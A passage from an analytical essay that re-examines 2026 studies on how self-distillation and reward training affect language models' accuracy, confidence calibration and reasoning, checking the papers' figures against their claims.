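In Zhang and colleagues' figures, self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons, although they write that it systematically worsened overconfidence and widened the gap in almost all settings. Confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. The largest change was in Qwen3-8B on science with SDPO, where confidence rose by 3.8 points and accuracy by 49.6.

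The trained models are still overconfident, most of them by 30 points or more, but less so than before this training. The smaller gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show that self-distillation teaches calibration. Qwen3-8B started at 97.1% confidence on tool use, so its confidence could rise by at most 2.9 points, and any larger gain in accuracy had to narrow the gap. Some of the changes are also tiny. The SDFT accuracies on tool use are consistent with a test of 68 questions, on which Qwen3-8B would have gained only two correct answers.

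The paper makes a similar claim about models in general, a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", and tests 12 commercial and open models on the chemistry questions. Many were badly overconfident, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 99.7% confidence and 71.9% accuracy. But Claude Opus 4.6 had 83.8% for both, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, with 60.8% confidence and 63.3% accuracy. Such varied results don't seem to support a general law, and the commercial developers haven't published enough about their training to connect any of the results to self-distillation.

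### Lost discrimination on tool use

The clearest damage in these tests is to discrimination. After SDFT on tool use, Qwen3-8B's gap, its average overconfidence, barely changed, but its strict ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model wrote nearly the same confidence, close to 1.0, after almost every answer, so those scores would have been little help to someone trying to find and check its least certain answers.

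Since strict ranking gives ties no credit, a low score can come from ties rather than from ranking wrong answers above right ones. The trained model scored 0.085. If every pair without a strict win were a tie, its AUROC would be 0.085 + 0.915/2 = 0.54, the highest value possible with that score, so its confidence is close to useless for finding mistakes. The untrained model's AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, so we can't tell from strict ranking alone how much better its confidence was.

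But strict ranking improved in six of the eight comparisons, and the only other fall was for Olmo on science with SDFT. All the SDPO models ranked their answers better than the untrained models did.

### Testing on a different subject

Borrowed confidence should be most harmful when a model keeps it on questions where it has learned little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with SDFT on one of two tasks and evaluating them on the other.

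| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Tool use | Science | 31.0% → 36.7% | 89.7% → 96.1% | 58.7 → 59.4 |
| Olmo | Tool use | Science | 33.8% → 32.9% | 83.1% → 90.3% | 49.3 → 57.4 |
| Qwen | Science | Tool use | 64.7% → 66.2% | 97.1% → 99.1% | 32.4 → 32.9 |
| Olmo | Science | Tool use | 54.4% → 50.0% | 91.1% → 87.2% | 36.7 → 37.2 |

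Olmo's results on science are the best evidence in the paper that self-distillation can make a model more overconfident. Its confidence rose by 7.2 points while its accuracy fell slightly, and its strict ranking fell from 0.488 to 0.287. In the other three cases, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than a point.

After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.599 on science, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a complete collapse of calibration. They compare this with 0.486 for a model trained on science itself. But the untrained model's ECE was already 0.587, so training on tool use hardly changed it.

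They also trained models on the two tasks in sequence. After training on science and then tool use, Qwen3-8B had the same tool-use accuracy as the untrained model, 64.7%, but its confidence was 99.9%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 32.4 to 35.2 points. The increase was small because confidence was already close to 100%, but none of it was warranted. Strict ranking fell to zero, meaning no right answer had a higher confidence than any wrong one.

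### Replacing the confidence target

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes what the student learns to write on the confidence line, but not how the teacher influences the answer. For each training question, the student answers eight times without help, and a program checks the answers. If five are right, the method writes 0.625 on the confidence line, both in the student's response and in the material the teacher sees. Training then proceeds as usual. With four or fewer samples, the models stayed overconfident, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the targets being too coarse (a single sample can give only 0 or 1).

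In all eight comparisons with ordinary self-distillation, the remedy brought the gap closer to zero and improved strict ranking, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. For Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT on tool use, the gap fell from +32.0 points to −0.7, and strict ranking rose from 0.085 to 0.555. That ranking result is the most convincing because lowering every confidence by the same amount couldn't have produced it.

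The near-zero gap makes the model look better calibrated than it is, since its ECE was 0.228. By the formulas given earlier, that error consists of about 0.11 of overconfidence and 0.12 of underconfidence, which cancel in the average. Other results overshoot into underconfidence. Qwen3-8B trained with SDFT on science ended 11.8 points underconfident. The paper praises a 0.6-billion-parameter model for stating about 30% confidence at about 58% accuracy, but that model is 28 points underconfident.

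The correction transferred only partly to a new subject. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had a much lower ECE on science than with ordinary SDFT (0.358 against 0.599), but it ranked its answers no better (0.348 against 0.353). After training on science, it stated 95.4% confidence on tool use and was right 64.7% of the time. The model seems to have learned roughly how confident to be on one kind of question, rather than the general skill of judging its own uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues say the correction teaches.

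### Shorter reasoning with fewer expressions of doubt

The teacher can also change how a model reasons. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, with and without a solution in the prompt, on 100 problems that it sometimes solved.

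| Material in the prompt | Score | Response length (tokens) | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, it was right 98% of the time, so there was little reason for it to express doubt. Its average next-token entropy fell from 0.385 to 0.218 nats, which was warranted with the solution visible.

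A student trained to write as if it had seen the solution must still answer without it. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses it had written without help, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct responses written with access to the solution, accuracy fell to 20.2%. Both sets contained only correct responses, so the harm came from how the responses reached their answers.

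SDPO had a similar effect. When the teacher had the full solution as context, AIME 2024 accuracy fell by 40.7% in the DeepSeek model, 12.1% in Qwen3-8B and 45.9% in Qwen3-1.7B, the last two with thinking mode on. Kim and colleagues give the example of a problem about filling a grid with six digits so that the rows and columns each add up to a given total. The SDPO model used only the condition on the rows and answered 1,000. A version trained with GRPO also used the condition on the columns and found the correct answer, 45.

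Kim and colleagues penalised the doubt words during GRPO training to test whether losing them had helped cause the decline. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This supports a causal role, but the penalty applied even in correct responses, so it may also have disrupted useful reasoning that contained those words.

Self-distillation does better when the test resembles the training data. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry set on which SDPO had beaten GRPO contains only six main types of question. Their mathematics training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the exams they tested on differed from those problems. The Salesforce group took its science questions from the same chemistry collection, which may help explain why SDPO raised accuracy on them so much. The gap narrowed on those questions, but it may not narrow on more varied ones.

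Token entropy fell from 0.378 to 0.248 nats in the DeepSeek model after SDPO and rose to 0.401 after GRPO. In Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, it went from 0.100 to 0.099 after SDPO and rose to 0.291 after GRPO. Kim and colleagues conclude that SDPO lowers internal uncertainty in both models, but the drop in Qwen3-8B is negligible.

These results make overconfidence likely but don't establish it. If accuracy falls from 55% to 33%, confidence must fall by 22 points to keep the gap the same. It might, because a model that reasons carelessly could reach a different wrong answer each time, so its answers would agree less often. Neither token entropy nor the number of doubt words measures this agreement. Kim and colleagues already sampled 16 responses per problem, so they could measure agreement among the final answers before and after training and compare it with how often the most common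 answer was right. They would also need to check whether answers with more agreement were still more likely to be right, using more problems than the 30 in AIME 2024.

### Does the teacher need the right solution?

If the student's certainty comes from the teacher's knowledge of the solution, a teacher without that knowledge should pass on less certainty. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual method with one in which the teacher sees a worked solution to a different problem and is told that it is not a hint. The comparison covers three Qwen3 models and three mathematics competitions.

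The unrelated solution worked about as well or better, giving the highest average accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% without training, 45.0% with a teacher that saw the correct solution and 55.8% with one that saw a solution to another problem. Training with a teacher that saw only the correct final answer lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 23.2% to 18.7%.

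Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from how a worked example changes the teacher's writing, rather than from the teacher's access to the answer. The same could be true of confidence. Ichihara and colleagues report only accuracy, but their design would make a good test of the Salesforce group's explanation. If a student whose teacher had an unrelated solution became just as confident as one whose teacher had the correct solution, access to the correct solution could not explain that confidence.

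### Reward training and one-sided calibration error

GRPO raised entropy in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, but it doesn't always make a model less certain. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers to mathematics problems. They report that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The same model and method gave different results, but the two groups used different problems, and Ma and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens, compared with 20,480 in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

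Ma and colleagues conclude that reward training worsens overconfidence. Their main evidence is one-sided calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They report that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on AIME 2024, but in their main table those figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the AIME 2024 figures are 0.431 and 0.505. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and sampling each one several times reduces the noise in the answers but doesn't add problems.

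The result also depends on how confidence is measured. The table compares the five-benchmark averages before and after GRPO, using token probabilities and stated percentages as measures of confidence. Accuracy differs between the two methods because asking the model to state its confidence requires a different prompt.

| Reading | Accuracy | ECE | One-sided error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
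| Stated percentage | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Three of the four error measurements improved. The exception is one-sided error, on which Ma and colleagues base their claim. They define it as a part of ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but after training they report 0.362 for one-sided error and 0.248 for ECE. At least one of those columns must have been calculated with a different formula.

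The meaning of the reported confidence values is also unclear. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of every token in a response. For a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 0.9999. The reported averages are more likely to be adjusted for length, in which case they measure how predictable the text is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

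We can't work out the gap between confidence and accuracy from the averages either. On AIME 2024, a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 27.5% would give a gap of 0.605 before training. ECE can't be smaller than this gap, but the table gives an ECE of 0.461, so the two figures must come from different readings or different questions. Only discrimination got worse by both readings, though some of that loss could come from the model correcting mistakes that had been easy to spot.

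### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues also argue that, in an overconfident model, training for accuracy works against training for calibration. Their proof assumes that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right responses more common, which raises the model's average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it.

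The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it works out what calibration requires, even though accuracy is exactly what the other goal is raising. Let a be the model's accuracy on a question, m₁ the mean confidence of its right responses and m₀ that of its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀, so the gap is

gap = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀ − a = m₀ − a(1 − m₁ + m₀)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the expression in brackets can't be negative, and in an overconfident model it is positive. Raising accuracy therefore narrows the gap as long as m₁ and m₀ stay the same, as they do in the idealised step in the proof.

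Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with 90% confidence in its right responses and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% and those two confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 86%, but the gap falls to 26 points. If the target stays fixed at 40%, as in the proof, the rise from 84% to 86% counts as a loss of calibration.

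Reward training can still cause overconfidence by raising m₁ and m₀ themselves. This can happen if the model learns to write a higher number every time, or if researchers compute confidence from token probabilities that training has pushed up. Ma and colleagues also note that a model trained to be nearly certain on its training questions may stay certain on similar questions that have different answers. This is a plausible route to overconfidence, but it depends on how learning generalises, not on a conflict between the two goals.

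One way to pursue both goals together is a method called RLCR, whose reward *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes as

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If a model is right with probability p and says so, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so an ideal learner has no reason to give up accuracy for calibration.

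In practice, RLCR sometimes lowers accuracy. In the Salesforce group's tests, it scored 3.8 to 8.7 points below GRPO in all four combinations of model and task. Ma and colleagues report a similar loss, with RLCR averaging 56.5% and GRPO 60.4%. But the GRPO model averaged 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of that difference may come from the prompt. With that prompt, RLCR beat GRPO on three of the five benchmarks.

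Ma and colleagues' own method rewards the tokens of the solution only for correctness and the tokens of the confidence line only for calibration. Like the Salesforce group, they sample eight answers and use the share that are right, but they set the target confidence for each answer by averaging this share with the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If five of the eight are right, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one, so the model can learn to tell them apart. The confidence reward is the negative absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target. In this example, a model that can't tell which of its answers are right does best by always stating 0.81, although only 62.5% of them are right. Their theorem that the method leads to calibrated confidence doesn't cover this case, because it requires a proper scoring rule and absolute distance isn't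 one.

The method nevertheless did well in practice, averaging 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. When they kept the separation but used only the share of right answers as the target, accuracy barely changed, at 60.5%, but ECE rose to 0.209.
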